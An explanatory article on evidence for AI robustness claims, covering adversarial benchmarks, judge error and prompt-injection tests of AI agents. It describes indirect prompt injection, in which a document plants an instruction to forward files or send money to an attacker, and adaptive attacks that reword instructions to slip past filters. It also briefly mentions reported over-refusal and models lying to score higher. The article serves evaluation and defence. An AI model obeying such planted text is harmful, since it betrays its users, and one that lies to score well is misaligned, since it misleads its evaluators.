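# Test suites, coverage criteria and ablation studies as evidence that an AI system is robust

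## What does a robustness claim assert, and what could support it?

In machine learning, robustness is the ability of a system to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. Researchers study it because a model can do very well on held-out test data and then fail in use. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) lists several such failures. A model that diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays had relied on incidental marks, such as hooks at the edges of the images. Another had matched certified ophthalmologists at grading eye scans for diabetic retinopathy, but in a field study in Thailand it could not grade many of the scans because the lighting in the clinics was poor. Coloured patches placed in a scene have made the visual flow system of self-driving cars fail.

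Developers who call a system robust usually offer one or more of three kinds of evidence: a score on a standard set of tests, a measure of how much of the system the tests exercised, or an experiment in which they removed a part and measured what changed. Any of these can be sound and still support very little, because so much depends on what the developer claimed.

### Turning a slogan into a claim

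A hypothetical AI assistant reads documents for office workers. A user uploads a file and asks for a summary, or for a reply to the email it came with. The danger is prompt injection, in which someone other than the user hides an instruction in the document ("forward this contract to the address below") and the assistant obeys it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a jailbreak, where the user works against the developer's rules.

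The product's developer added three safeguards to prevent harmful behaviour. An input filter scans each document for suspicious text before the model reads it. The model has been trained to ignore planted instructions. An output filter checks the reply, and any action the model proposes, before either takes effect. The developer runs the assistant on 300 cases, each a document with one planted instruction, and announces that "our assistant is robust to malicious documents".

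Nobody could test that sentence as it stands. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) starts from the common intuition that a robust model is one in which small changes of input cause small changes of output, and points out that this leaves open which changes and outputs count and how stable the outputs must be. It separates the question "robustness of what" from the question "robustness to what". Freiesleben and Grote make a similar distinction more strictly, calling a target robust if changes to something else, within a stated range, move the target by no more than a stated tolerance. In practice, a robustness claim needs five parts, which the table adapts from *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026).

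| Part of the claim | What the developer of the assistant might write |
|---|---|
| System and version | Version 2.1 of the assistant, with all three safeguards switched on |
| Behaviour to be kept | The assistant does what the user asked and carries out no instruction planted in the document |
| Conditions or threat model | The attacker knows how the safeguards work but cannot see the model's internal parameters, controls the text of one document, and may try 100 drafts on an account of their own before sending it |
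| Metric | The share of the 300 cases in which the assistant carries out the planted instruction |
| Pass mark | No more than 1 per cent, which is three cases |

A developer who writes the claim out can see its gaps. An assistant that refused to open any file would pass on this metric, so a careful developer would add a second one for ordinary documents. The right metric also depends on which mistakes are most serious. Tamponi and colleagues compare a video filter for children, which may reject many acceptable videos as long as it lets no harmful one through, with a shoplifting detector, whose operators may accept false alarms to catch most thieves. The pass mark varies in the same way, and Freiesleben and Grote would set a much stricter one for a clinical model than for a model that spots emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

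The threat model is the most important entry in the table. It records what the attacker knows, what they can change and what resources they have. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that a claim without a threat model is often either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify. The slogan about malicious documents is both. A critic could refute it by imagining an attacker who rewrites the model's parameters, and the developer could dismiss any real failure by replying that they didn't mean that sort of document. On the attacker's knowledge, Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender should rely on secrecy only for something, such as a key, that they can easily replace and that the attacker cannot extract by querying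 the system. This is why the attacker in the table knows about the filters.

### Disturbance and attack, average and worst case

The document assistant has to withstand an attacker, but many systems mostly face changes that nobody intends. Noise, blur, a worn sensor or a new brand of scanner can all degrade a model, and so can a slow change in the population it serves, which researchers call distribution shift. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of a model that learned to recognise COVID-19 from the symptoms of 2020. By the end of 2022 the virus had mutated several times, and a dry cough and a lost sense of smell had become weaker signs of it. Natural robustness is robustness to changes that arise by themselves, and adversarial robustness is robustness to changes that somebody designs to cause an error. Evidence for one is poor evidence for the other. Not every system needs both, since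 an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus, for example, may have no attacker to worry about.

Average-case and worst-case claims differ along another line. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, describe a public leaderboard for image classifiers that uses both. For common corruptions such as noise and blur, they take accuracy on the corrupted images and average it over the kinds of corruption and their severities. For attacks, they count an image as a success only if the classifier gets it right under every change that the rules permit. In symbols, with *L* for the size of the model's error, the two quantities are:

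- average case: mean over inputs of [ mean over disturbances of *L* ]
- worst case: mean over inputs of [ maximum over permitted changes of *L* ]

Both scores take a mean across the test inputs and differ only in the inner operation. Even a worst-case score is therefore an average, and a model with a good score may still fail badly on a particular class of image.

Robustness to natural disturbance and robustness to attack can each be measured on average or in the worst case. An engineer can look for the single worst combination of fog and glare that a car might meet. Carlini and colleagues count this among the main reasons to attack a system that has no enemies, since chance is unlikely to make it fail if a determined adversary cannot. A test against attacks can also produce only an average. The claim in the table lets the attacker pick the best of 100 drafts for each document. If the developer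 runs 300 ready-made documents once each, the result is an average over whatever the documents happened to contain, which supports only a weaker claim. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that even randomly generated disturbances come from a range that a person defined, and that this range only approximates the world.

### What tests can refute and what mathematics can prove

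Random sampling estimates averages well, and Carlini and colleagues note that a few hundred or a few thousand draws are often enough. But sampling is close to useless for supporting a claim about every input in a class. In their example, a system fails one time in a billion. The chance that a million random tests reveal any failure is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or just under 0.1 per cent, so a tester would almost certainly report the same perfect record as for a system that never fails.

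Testing every input is also impossible in practice. One of RobustBench's standard settings uses colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels and lets the attacker shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. That gives 17 choices for each of 3,072 values, so the number of permitted versions of a single photograph is nearly 3,800 digits long. An attacker with access to the model doesn't need to try them all. They can calculate which small changes increase the model's error, keep adjusting the photograph in that direction, and find a failure in seconds that random testing might never find.

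This makes adversarial robustness what Carlini and colleagues call a negative goal, meaning that the defender has to show that no attack works. A failed attack gives the claim some support, in proportion to how hard and how cleverly the attacker tried. A successful attack refutes the claim if it stays within the stated threat model and the claim is one that a single failure can contradict. If a developer claims robustness to changes up to a certain size, a larger change that fools the model may be informative, but it does not refute the claim. Similarly, one counterexample refutes "No document of this kind will ever succeed", but the assistant's developer set a pass mark of 1 per cent, so its claim can survive three.

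Certification can prove robustness within limits. It is a mathematical proof that a model's answer stays the same for every input in a defined region, usually all the images within a small distance of one image. One method is to calculate an upper limit on how much the model's internal scores can change inside that region. If the right answer scores 3 points above the next-highest answer, and the calculation shows that no permitted change can shrink that lead by more than 2, then no permitted change can alter the answer, including changes nobody has thought of.

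Croce and colleagues explain that it generally takes too much computation to find the true share of images on which a classifier withstands every permitted change, but attacks and certificates can bound it. Attacks give an upper bound, since each success removes an image from the count, so a weak attack makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Certificates give a lower bound, which is often far too low, especially when the developers did not train the model with certification in mind.

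A certificate is also local. Carlini and colleagues note that the proof generally covers a specific set of examples and gives no guarantee about the next input, which is the one users care about. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that under certain assumptions no model that does something interesting can have the same safety margin around every realistic input. For example, suppose a classifier of handwritten digits must meet this requirement: whenever it reads an image as a 2, it also reads every image within a fixed distance as a 2. If it reads one image as a 2 and another as a 7, the two can be joined by a chain of realistic images, each within that distance of the one before. The classifier must then read the second image in the chain as a 2, therefore also the third, and so on up to the image it reads as a 7, which is a contradiction. It can meet the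 requirement only if it reads every image as a 2 or none.

The argument assumes that such a chain exists, which Hornischer finds plausible for images but does not defend at length. His main theorem drops this assumption and relies on more abstract principles. The conclusion can be avoided, for example, by letting the margin vary from input to input or by accepting a probabilistic guarantee. But a uniform margin around every input is probably the wrong requirement, since the answer should change somewhere between an image of a 2 and an image of a 7.

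This kind of certification is even less useful for the document assistant. The attacker can write anything in the document, so the malicious version need not be within a small distance of a harmless one. The developer therefore has to rely on testing.

### The terms and the three kinds of evidence

A test suite is a fixed collection of test cases with a scoring rule, applied the same way to every system. The 300 documents form one if a case counts as failed whenever the assistant carries out the planted instruction. A suite's usefulness is limited by its construct validity, the degree to which it measures what its makers say it measures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that a set of supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model could answer without failing at anything.

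Many suites use fixed attacks that were written before the system under test existed and are not adapted to it. One example is AutoAttack, the standard tool of RobustBench, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and needs no tuning for the model. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard. In an adaptive attack, by contrast, the attacker studies the defence and revises the attack to defeat it, for instance by rewording a planted instruction after seeing which phrasings the input filter blocks. Nasr and colleagues criticise developers of language-model defences for testing mostly against fixed collections of old attacks, or against generic attack programs given little compute.

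The usual score for classifiers is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried on each. The leading model in Croce and colleagues' table classified 92.23 per cent of clean images correctly, and 66.56 per cent under attack.

For language models it is more often the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of cases in which at least one attempt does. Suppose the developer of the assistant tries ten wordings of each of 300 planted instructions, and 30 of the 3,000 attempts succeed, each in a different case. The rate is then 1 per cent of attempts or 10 per cent of cases, and the assistant passes or clearly fails depending on which figure the developer reports. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods in which the one rated at 89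 per cent had 392 tries at each request, while the one rated at 31 per cent was scored on a single try. A request with a 1 per cent chance of working on each try has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

Results can vary by chance with the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training or test run. If only the seed changes, the assistant may obey a planted instruction that it previously ignored in the same document.

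A coverage criterion specifies a set of things to test, and coverage is the share of them that a test suite exercises. The developer might list 20 combinations of file type and hiding place, such as the body of a PDF or a comment in a spreadsheet. If the 300 documents include 12 of them, coverage is 60 per cent. Other criteria measure activity inside the model. Neuron coverage, for example, is the share of a network's neurons (its basic computing units) whose output passes a threshold on at least one test input.

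An ablation removes or replaces part of a system and measures how the result changes. To find out what the output filter contributes, the developer switches it off, leaves the other two safeguards on, and reruns the same 300 documents. Removing a single component from the full system in this way is called a leave-one-out ablation. Carlini and colleagues include ablations in their checklist for evaluating defences, where they also advise attacking a similar undefended model to check that the attack works there.

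The three kinds of evidence therefore show different things. A test suite score shows whether the system passed, coverage measures how wide a range of cases the developer tried, and an ablation shows which part produced the result. The assistant could score a perfect 300 out of 300 while every one of those documents hid its instruction in the body of a PDF, and the developer would see this only from a coverage figure. The whole score could also come from an output filter that blocks every outgoing email, wanted or not, while the model obeys each planted instruction it reads. The developer would learn that by switching the filter off.

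## How does a standardised test suite turn a claim into a score?

A standardised suite fixes the inputs, the permitted disturbance, the attacks and the scoring rule in advance, so the developer supplies only the model and has little room to choose test conditions that suit it. RobustBench, the leaderboard for image classifiers, is a useful example to follow step by step because its organisers published their reasons for each of these decisions.

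### The limit and the admitted models

The best-known of its leaderboards uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as deer, ship and truck. The attacker knows everything about the classifier and may change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, so a red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. Researchers write this limit as 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures only the largest change to any single value, so the attacker may alter every value in the photograph at once. Croce and colleagues took the limit from earlier papers, where researchers had chosen it to be small enough that the correct label should stay the same. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, they set it at 4/255.

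RobustBench excludes three kinds of classifier. The first kind has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Most strong attacks follow gradients, which are calculations of how the model's error would change if each colour value moved slightly. If a classifier first rounds its input to a few coarse levels, a gradient attack has no direction to follow, although the classifier may be no harder to fool by other means. The second kind has a random component, so it may give different answers to the same photograph. The third kind solves an optimisation problem for each photograph, and working out gradients through that process takes an extreme amount of computation or is impossible. Croce and colleagues concede that these rules may bias the leaderboard, but they preferred reliable scores for fewer models to inflated scores for all. That seems the right choice for a ranking, though it leaves the developer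 of an excluded model without a standard test.

An entrant must also have a public paper and share the trained model, and the organisers then run the test themselves. If an entrant reports AutoAttack results without sharing the model, the organisers label the entry unverified and may later remove it.

### Four attacks with fixed settings

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack to remove the tester's choices from the test. The usual attack at the time, projected gradient descent, repeatedly changes the photograph in the direction that raises the model's error, and pulls it back inside the limit if a step goes too far. The tester has to choose the step size, and a bad choice makes the attack fail and the model look robust.

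AutoAttack's first component adjusts its step size automatically. It runs for 100 steps, starting with a step size twice the limit. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the error or the search has stalled, it halves the step size and restarts from the best version of the photograph found so far.

The second component runs the same search with a different measure of error. A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the scores are 9 for the correct class and 6 and 3 for the other two. The correct class then gets a probability of about 95 per cent, and an attack can measure whether a small change lowers it. If the developer multiplies all the scores by 100, the classifier gives the same answers, but the probability is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. The gradient of the usual error measure,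 cross-entropy, becomes zero and the attack stops working. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published model whose gradients had vanished for almost every colour value. Dividing the scores by a constant gave a much more accurate result.

Their replacement is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR (a logit is one of these raw scores):

DLR = −(score of correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

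With scores of 9, 6 and 3, this gives −(9 − 6)/(9 − 3) = −0.5. Scores of 900, 600 and 300 give the same result, so multiplying the scores no longer hides weaknesses. AutoAttack uses a variant to try to push the photograph towards each of nine wrong classes in turn.

The third component, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the answer and succeeds if that change falls within the limit. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients and uses the model's scores to select the ones that help. It makes up to 5,000 queries. All four components use the same settings for every model.

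### Robust accuracy on ten images

The exact definition of robust accuracy for *n* images is

robust accuracy = (1/*n*) × Σ *r*ᵢ

where *r*ᵢ is 1 if the classifier labels image *i* correctly under every permitted change, and 0 otherwise. Since nobody can try every change, the suite gives an image a 1 if the classifier gets the original right and all four attacks fail on it.

The table shows this calculation for ten hypothetical images. Here each attack runs on every image the classifier got right before any attack, including those on which an earlier attack succeeded, to show how much the attacks overlap. This doesn't change the total.

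| Image | Original | Cross-entropy attack | DLR attack | FAB | Square Attack | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | fooled | right | right | right | 0 |
| 2 | right | fooled | fooled | right | right | 0 |
| 3 | right | fooled | fooled | fooled | right | 0 |
| 4 | right | right | fooled | fooled | right | 0 |
| 5 | right | right | right | right | fooled | 0 |
| 6 to 9 | right | right | right | right | right | 1 each |
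| 10 | wrong | – | – | – | – | 0 |

The model's ordinary accuracy is 90 per cent. Its accuracy under each of the four attacks is 60, 60, 70 and 80 per cent, and a developer who reported the mean would claim 67.5 per cent. Robust accuracy counts only the images the model classifies correctly under all four attacks, because a real attacker needs only one method that works. Here that is 4 out of 10 images, or 40 per cent, which is lower than the figure for any single attack because the attacks succeed on different images.

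Image 5 would also trigger a warning. Square Attack has no access to the model's internals, so it should do worse than the gradient attacks, which do. If it succeeds on images where those attacks failed, something about the model is probably interfering with them. AutoAttack prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, or more than 20 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. In the table, Square Attack lowers robust accuracy from 50 to 40 per cent.

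Croce and colleagues added the flag after examining a classifier by Xiao and colleagues, who had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4 per cent. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.50 per cent. Because Square Attack had done much better than the gradient attacks, the leaderboard's organisers ran it again with 30 random starts instead of one, which reduced the figure further, to 7.40 per cent. The leaderboard has a separate column for such cases, "best known robust accuracy", which records the lowest figure any attack has achieved.

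### What happened when one test replaced many

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published classifiers without random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers, and more than 30 for 8 of those. For the remaining classifier, the result differed from the reported figure by 0.03 points, and its makers had used an attack with 180 restarts that required far more computation. Croce and Hein also obtained nine results for classifiers with random components, but they had to modify the attacks, for example by averaging each gradient over 20 calculations. All nine results were lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

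The rankings changed too, which is the better argument for standardisation. A 2018 classifier trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, had a reported robust accuracy of 47.04 per cent. A 2019 variant, adversarial interpolation training, had a reported 68.7 per cent. Under AutoAttack, the older classifier scored 44.04 per cent and the newer one 36.45. Anyone choosing by the published figures would have picked the weaker defence, believing it was more than 20 points better.

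The results also show why one attack is not enough. A classifier by Pang and colleagues still classified 89.48 per cent of images correctly under the cross-entropy attack, but none under the DLR attack. A developer who ran only the cross-entropy attack would have reported an excellent result in good faith.

The count should be read with some caution. Several of the original papers tested on only part of the data, so the smallest differences mean little. Some researchers did not reply when Croce and Hein asked for their models, or could not supply them, so nobody knows how those defences would have done.

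### Where the leaderboard stands

In April 2026 the leading CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench had an ordinary accuracy of 93.68 per cent and a robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent, up from 66.56 per cent for the leader in 2021. An early edition of RobustBench also listed a classifier with no defence, which scored 94.78 per cent on ordinary photographs and 0.00 per cent under attack. Despite the progress since 2021, the best entry still fails on more than a quarter of the photographs under changes that a person would hardly notice.

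The runner-up, MeanSparse, would rank first without the second column. It is a modification of the leading model and scored 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, but an attack that works around the added component reduced its score to 73.10. The same thing happened on the leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, where the leader scored 42.66 per cent. RobustBench lists MeanSparse there at 44.78 under AutoAttack, with a best known score of 42.25.

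The top of the table has changed little recently. The leading model dates from 2024, and *VanillaBench* (2026), which takes its models from the leaderboard, counts 98 robust classifiers for this setting, all published between 2018 and 2024. As of August 2025, the project's code had last changed on 31 March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Researchers still use the suite, but sometimes alter it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and tests on a quarter of the images, and its scores are about 0.5 points higher than the official ones. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between first and second place, so scores from a shortened run should not go in the same table as official ones.

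### Average error on fog, noise and blur

Suites that test robustness to natural disturbances do not need an attacker. The standard example is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They damaged each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs in 15 ways, including snow, frost, fog, three types of noise, four types of blur and the blockiness of heavy JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so there are 75 damaged versions of every photograph.

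A plain average of the errors would give most weight to the corruptions that every classifier finds difficult. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For each corruption *c*,

corruption error(*c*) = (sum of the model's error rates on *c* over the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates on *c* over the five severities)

and the mean of the 15 results is the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100 per cent by definition, and lower is better. A second version subtracts each model's error on clean photographs before dividing, to show how much the damage costs a model apart from how good it was to begin with.

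The choice of formula can decide which model ranks first. Suppose AlexNet is wrong on 50 per cent of brightened photographs and 90 per cent of noisy ones. Model A is wrong on 20 and 80 per cent, and model B on 35 and 65, so both have a plain average error of 50 per cent. If each error is first divided by AlexNet's, A scores (20/50 + 80/90)/2, or 64 per cent, and B scores (35/50 + 65/90)/2, or 71 per cent. Model A now ranks first because the same gain in percentage points counts for more where AlexNet made fewer errors. A hospital with noisy scanners would be better off with B, which makes fewer errors on noisy images. The corruption leaderboards on RobustBench use plain average accuracy, so their scores are on a different scale from ImageNet-C's mean corruption error.

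Croce and colleagues found that RobustBench classifiers with higher accuracy under attack usually also did better on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. But this is a tendency across one collection of models, so a developer who wants to claim robustness to fog still has to test on fog.

### Suites for language models and agents

A test suite for language models needs more parts than one for image classifiers, because a language model can answer a harmful request in countless ways, some of them harmless, while a photograph of a ship has one correct label. The suite has a list of harmful requests or planted instructions, a set of attacks that wrap or hide them, and a judge that decides whether each answer counts as a failure. It should also score useful work separately, because an assistant that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Image classifiers don't need a separate score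 because robust accuracy already counts correct labels, so a classifier that called every photograph a ship would be perfectly stable but score only 10 per cent.

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *AgentDojo* (2024), is close to the case of the document assistant. It tests agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a bank account, against what NIST, the US standards agency, calls agent hijacking or indirect prompt injection. In one sort of case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and a text that the agent reads along the way tells it to send money to the attacker. The first version has four simulated settings:

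| Setting | User's tasks | Attacker's tasks | Cases (every pairing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack messages | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

A later version of AgentDojo has 14 attacker tasks in the office setting, which brings the total to 949 cases and gives office cases more weight in the average. If an agent obeyed the attacker in 10 per cent of office cases and 30 per cent of all others, its attack success rate would be 22 per cent on the first version and 18 per cent on the later one, with no change in the agent. Readers therefore need to know the version to interpret an AgentDojo score.

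AgentDojo produces three scores: the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes under attack, and the share of cases in which it does what the attacker wanted. A comparison reported in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) shows why all three matter. It includes PIPETTE, a training method from researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH that teaches an agent to check each action against the user's request. Ready-made injections worked against the trained agents less than half a per cent of the time on average. Under one attack on the small model Qwen3-4B, a detection tool, PromptGuard, blocked slightly more attempts than PIPETTE, so it would rank higher on attack success alone. But PromptGuard discarded every document it flagged, along with the information the agent needed, and the agent finished the user's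 task only 16.19 per cent of the time.

PIPETTE's training did not visibly reduce the model's usefulness. Without an attack, the trained Qwen3-4B completed 63 of 97 tasks (64.95 per cent), compared with 60 (61.86 per cent) for the original. The three-task difference could easily be chance, so it is not good evidence that training helped.

Suites of harmful requests can score usefulness in a similar way. Scale AI's *Fortress* has 1,010 adversarial prompts on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and fraud, each paired with a harmless prompt. A model gets a risk score from the adversarial prompts and an over-refusal score from the harmless ones. The table ranks models by risk and puts over-refusal in brackets. This is a weakness, because a model that refuses a great many harmless prompts can still rank first. The Safety Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis also tests both harmful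 and legitimate requests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*.

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, sets most of its grades by comparison with a reference system built from openly available models. Version 1.0, from December 2024, has 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of hazard. Half are public for practice, and MLCommons keeps the other half private for official scores. A group of language models judges whether each answer breaks the rules. "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many violations as the reference, "Very Good" means less than half as many, and "Excellent" means violations in fewer than 0.1 per cent of answers. If the reference breaks the rules 2 per cent of the time, any system between 1 and 3 per cent is "Good". The grade is easy to read, but it depends partly on the reference,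 so buyers with their own limit need the percentage. AILuminate counts a refusal as acceptable, so it should be paired with a test of usefulness.

Version 1.0 consists mostly of requests with no attack added. In October 2025 MLCommons released version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark, which compares a system's answers to requests with and without a jailbreak and reports the difference.

### How errors by the judge move the score

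AgentDojo mostly avoids having to judge text. After each test, a short program checks the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether the forbidden email or payment went out. When the harm is in the text itself, testers usually use another language model as a judge, which sometimes makes mistakes.

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues measured them in *JailbreakBench* (2024), using 300 answers that people had labelled. A simple rule that looked for phrases of refusal agreed with the human majority on 56 per cent of answers. The language model Llama 3 70B agreed on 90.7 per cent. It missed 5.5 per cent of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11.6 per cent of the acceptable ones. The first Llama Guard, which Meta had built specifically to label unsafe text, missed 60.9 per cent of the harmful answers. These judges are old now, but the arithmetic is the same for any judge. If *p* is the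 true share of harmful answers, *s* the share of harmful answers the judge catches and *f* the share of acceptable answers it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

With Llama 3's figures, a model that gives harmful answers 10 per cent of the time would score 0.10 × 0.945 + 0.90 × 0.116, or 19.9 per cent. A model that gives them 20 per cent of the time would score 28.2 per cent, so it would look only about 1.4 times as bad when it is twice as bad. A model that never gives a harmful answer would score 11.6 per cent. In practice false alarms would probably be rarer, because the 300 answers included many borderline ones and a flat refusal is easy to recognise.

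False alarms matter most for the best systems, because nearly all of their answers are acceptable and the judge could wrongly fail any of them. The document assistant passes if it fails no more than three of its 300 cases. A judge with a false alarm rate of only 2 per cent would wrongly fail about six answers from a flawless assistant, which would then miss the pass mark. A judge that overlooks failures has the opposite effect. If it caught only half of them, a true failure rate of 1.8 per cent would be measured as 0.9 per cent, and the assistant would pass.

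A tester who has people label a sample of answers can estimate *s* and *f*, then calculate the true rate as *p* = (measured rate − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). This works only if the judge has the same error rates for every model. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of harmful answers from two models, but wrongly flags 1 per cent of acceptable answers from model A and 3 per cent from model B, perhaps because B often discusses the dangerous subject at length before declining. If the true rates are 4 per cent for A and 3 per cent for B, the measured rates are 4.8 and 5.8 per cent, so B ranks lower even though it is safer. Testers should therefore check the judge on answers from each model they compare. Scale AI tries to limit such errors with a panel of judges and a separate marking guide for each prompt.

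### The latest scores for frontier models

The broadest public set of results is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, and collects attacks through public competitions with prize money. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the company says it funds these public evaluations itself and controls the findings, although it developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models are among those tested.

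For chemical and biological misuse, the tracker gives the chance that a jailbreak works in one attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4 per cent on chemical requests and 2.9 per cent on biological ones, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7 and 6.2 per cent. For prompt injection, iAfrica gives the chance of at least one success in 15 attacks, which was 2.3 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

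Nemotron's 94.3 per cent is the rate at which at least one of 15 attacks succeeds, so it cannot be compared directly with a single-attack rate or taken to mean that the model obeys almost every planted instruction. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 17 per cent for Nemotron and about 0.16 per cent for Argon, whose published figure is 2.3 per cent. Real attacks are not independent, because a model that falls for one trick often falls for its variants, so these conversions are rough. The gap between the models is 41-fold in the published figures, but the conversions show that it might be over 100-fold for a single attack.

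A rate per attempt also depends on who is attacking. In Gray Swan's competition of November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8 per cent succeeded, but only 1,179 of the participants broke any model. A more skilled crowd would have succeeded more often against the same models. Such figures are useful for comparing models that faced the same people, but much less useful for estimating what a determined expert could do.

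FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, avoids this by running the same number of attacks on every model. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 designed with expert guidance, all built from publicly documented techniques. FAR.AI counts universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. It found 448 for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attack that worked on 70 per cent of the requests would not be counted, so a model with a score of zero may still have answered many harmful requests.

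## Does a good score on a fixed suite predict resistance to new attacks?

A score on a fixed suite measures how a system did on the cases in that suite, but a buyer usually cares about other cases. Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, explains that the US standards agency distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is an estimate of performance on the broader population of similar questions. If the questions are a fair sample of that population, a statistician can estimate generalised accuracy from the benchmark score. That estimate doesn't cover an attacker, who keeps looking until they find a case that works. To learn whether a good score predicts resistance to attackers, researchers have to test the same systems both on a fixed suite and against attackers who search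 this way.

### Prompt-injection defences under both kinds of attack

The most direct comparison is from June 2026, when He, Wang and colleagues tested seven published defences on AgentDojo in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They ran AgentDojo's built-in fixed attacks on 420 cases, and also ran six adaptive attacks, in which a program revised the planted instruction after each try. For each defence, they recorded the success rate of the most successful attack of each kind. On Qwen3-4B, these rates averaged 21.7 per cent for fixed attacks and 41.8 per cent for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

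The near-doubling on Qwen3-4B may overstate what adaptation adds. Adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40 cases, chosen from those in which the undefended model was already vulnerable. That choice alone can raise the measured attack success rate. Suppose a fixed attack defeats a defence in 84 of the 420 cases, or 20 per cent, and all 84 are among 200 cases in which it also breaks the undefended model. A tester who sampled only from those 200 would measure a rate of about 42 per cent with the same attack. The team was also presenting its own defence, which did better than the other seven.

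The ranking of the defences is better evidence, because on each model they were all tested on the same 40 cases. The table shows six of the seven defences on Qwen3-4B. Its figures are averages over the attacks of each kind, so they are lower than the averages of the highest rates.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of fixed attacks | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | A separate model scans documents for injections | 3.33% | 33.8% |
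| MetaSecAlign | Training teaches the model to ignore planted instructions | 3.52% | 12.5% |
| MELON | A second run without the user's request checks whether the agent takes the same actions | 3.86% | 20.8% |
| PromptGuard | A separate model scans documents for injections | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The system repeats the user's request after the document | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| DataSentinel | A test checks whether the document stops a model from repeating a secret key | 23.4% | 27.9% |

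PIGuard has the lowest rate of the six defences under fixed attacks and the highest under adaptive ones. Prompt Sandwiching moves from fifth place to second, although its rate hardly changes. If the 40 cases were simply harder, all the defences would probably do worse on them by roughly similar amounts, so the choice of cases does not easily explain the change in ranking. It seems more likely that PIGuard had learned to recognise the fixed attacks. The fixed scores still had some value, since MetaSecAlign did well on both tests.

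The gap also appears with PIPETTE, the training method whose developers had adaptive attackers in mind. Its agents gave way to ready-made injections less than half a per cent of the time. In *PIPETTE*, the November paper that introduced the method, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also let attack programs revise their injections for about 250 tries per case. The success rate then ranged from 0 to 10 per cent across three models, again on 40 cases, so the worst result was four hijacked tasks. The highest rate is still low, but it is many times the rate for ready-made injections.

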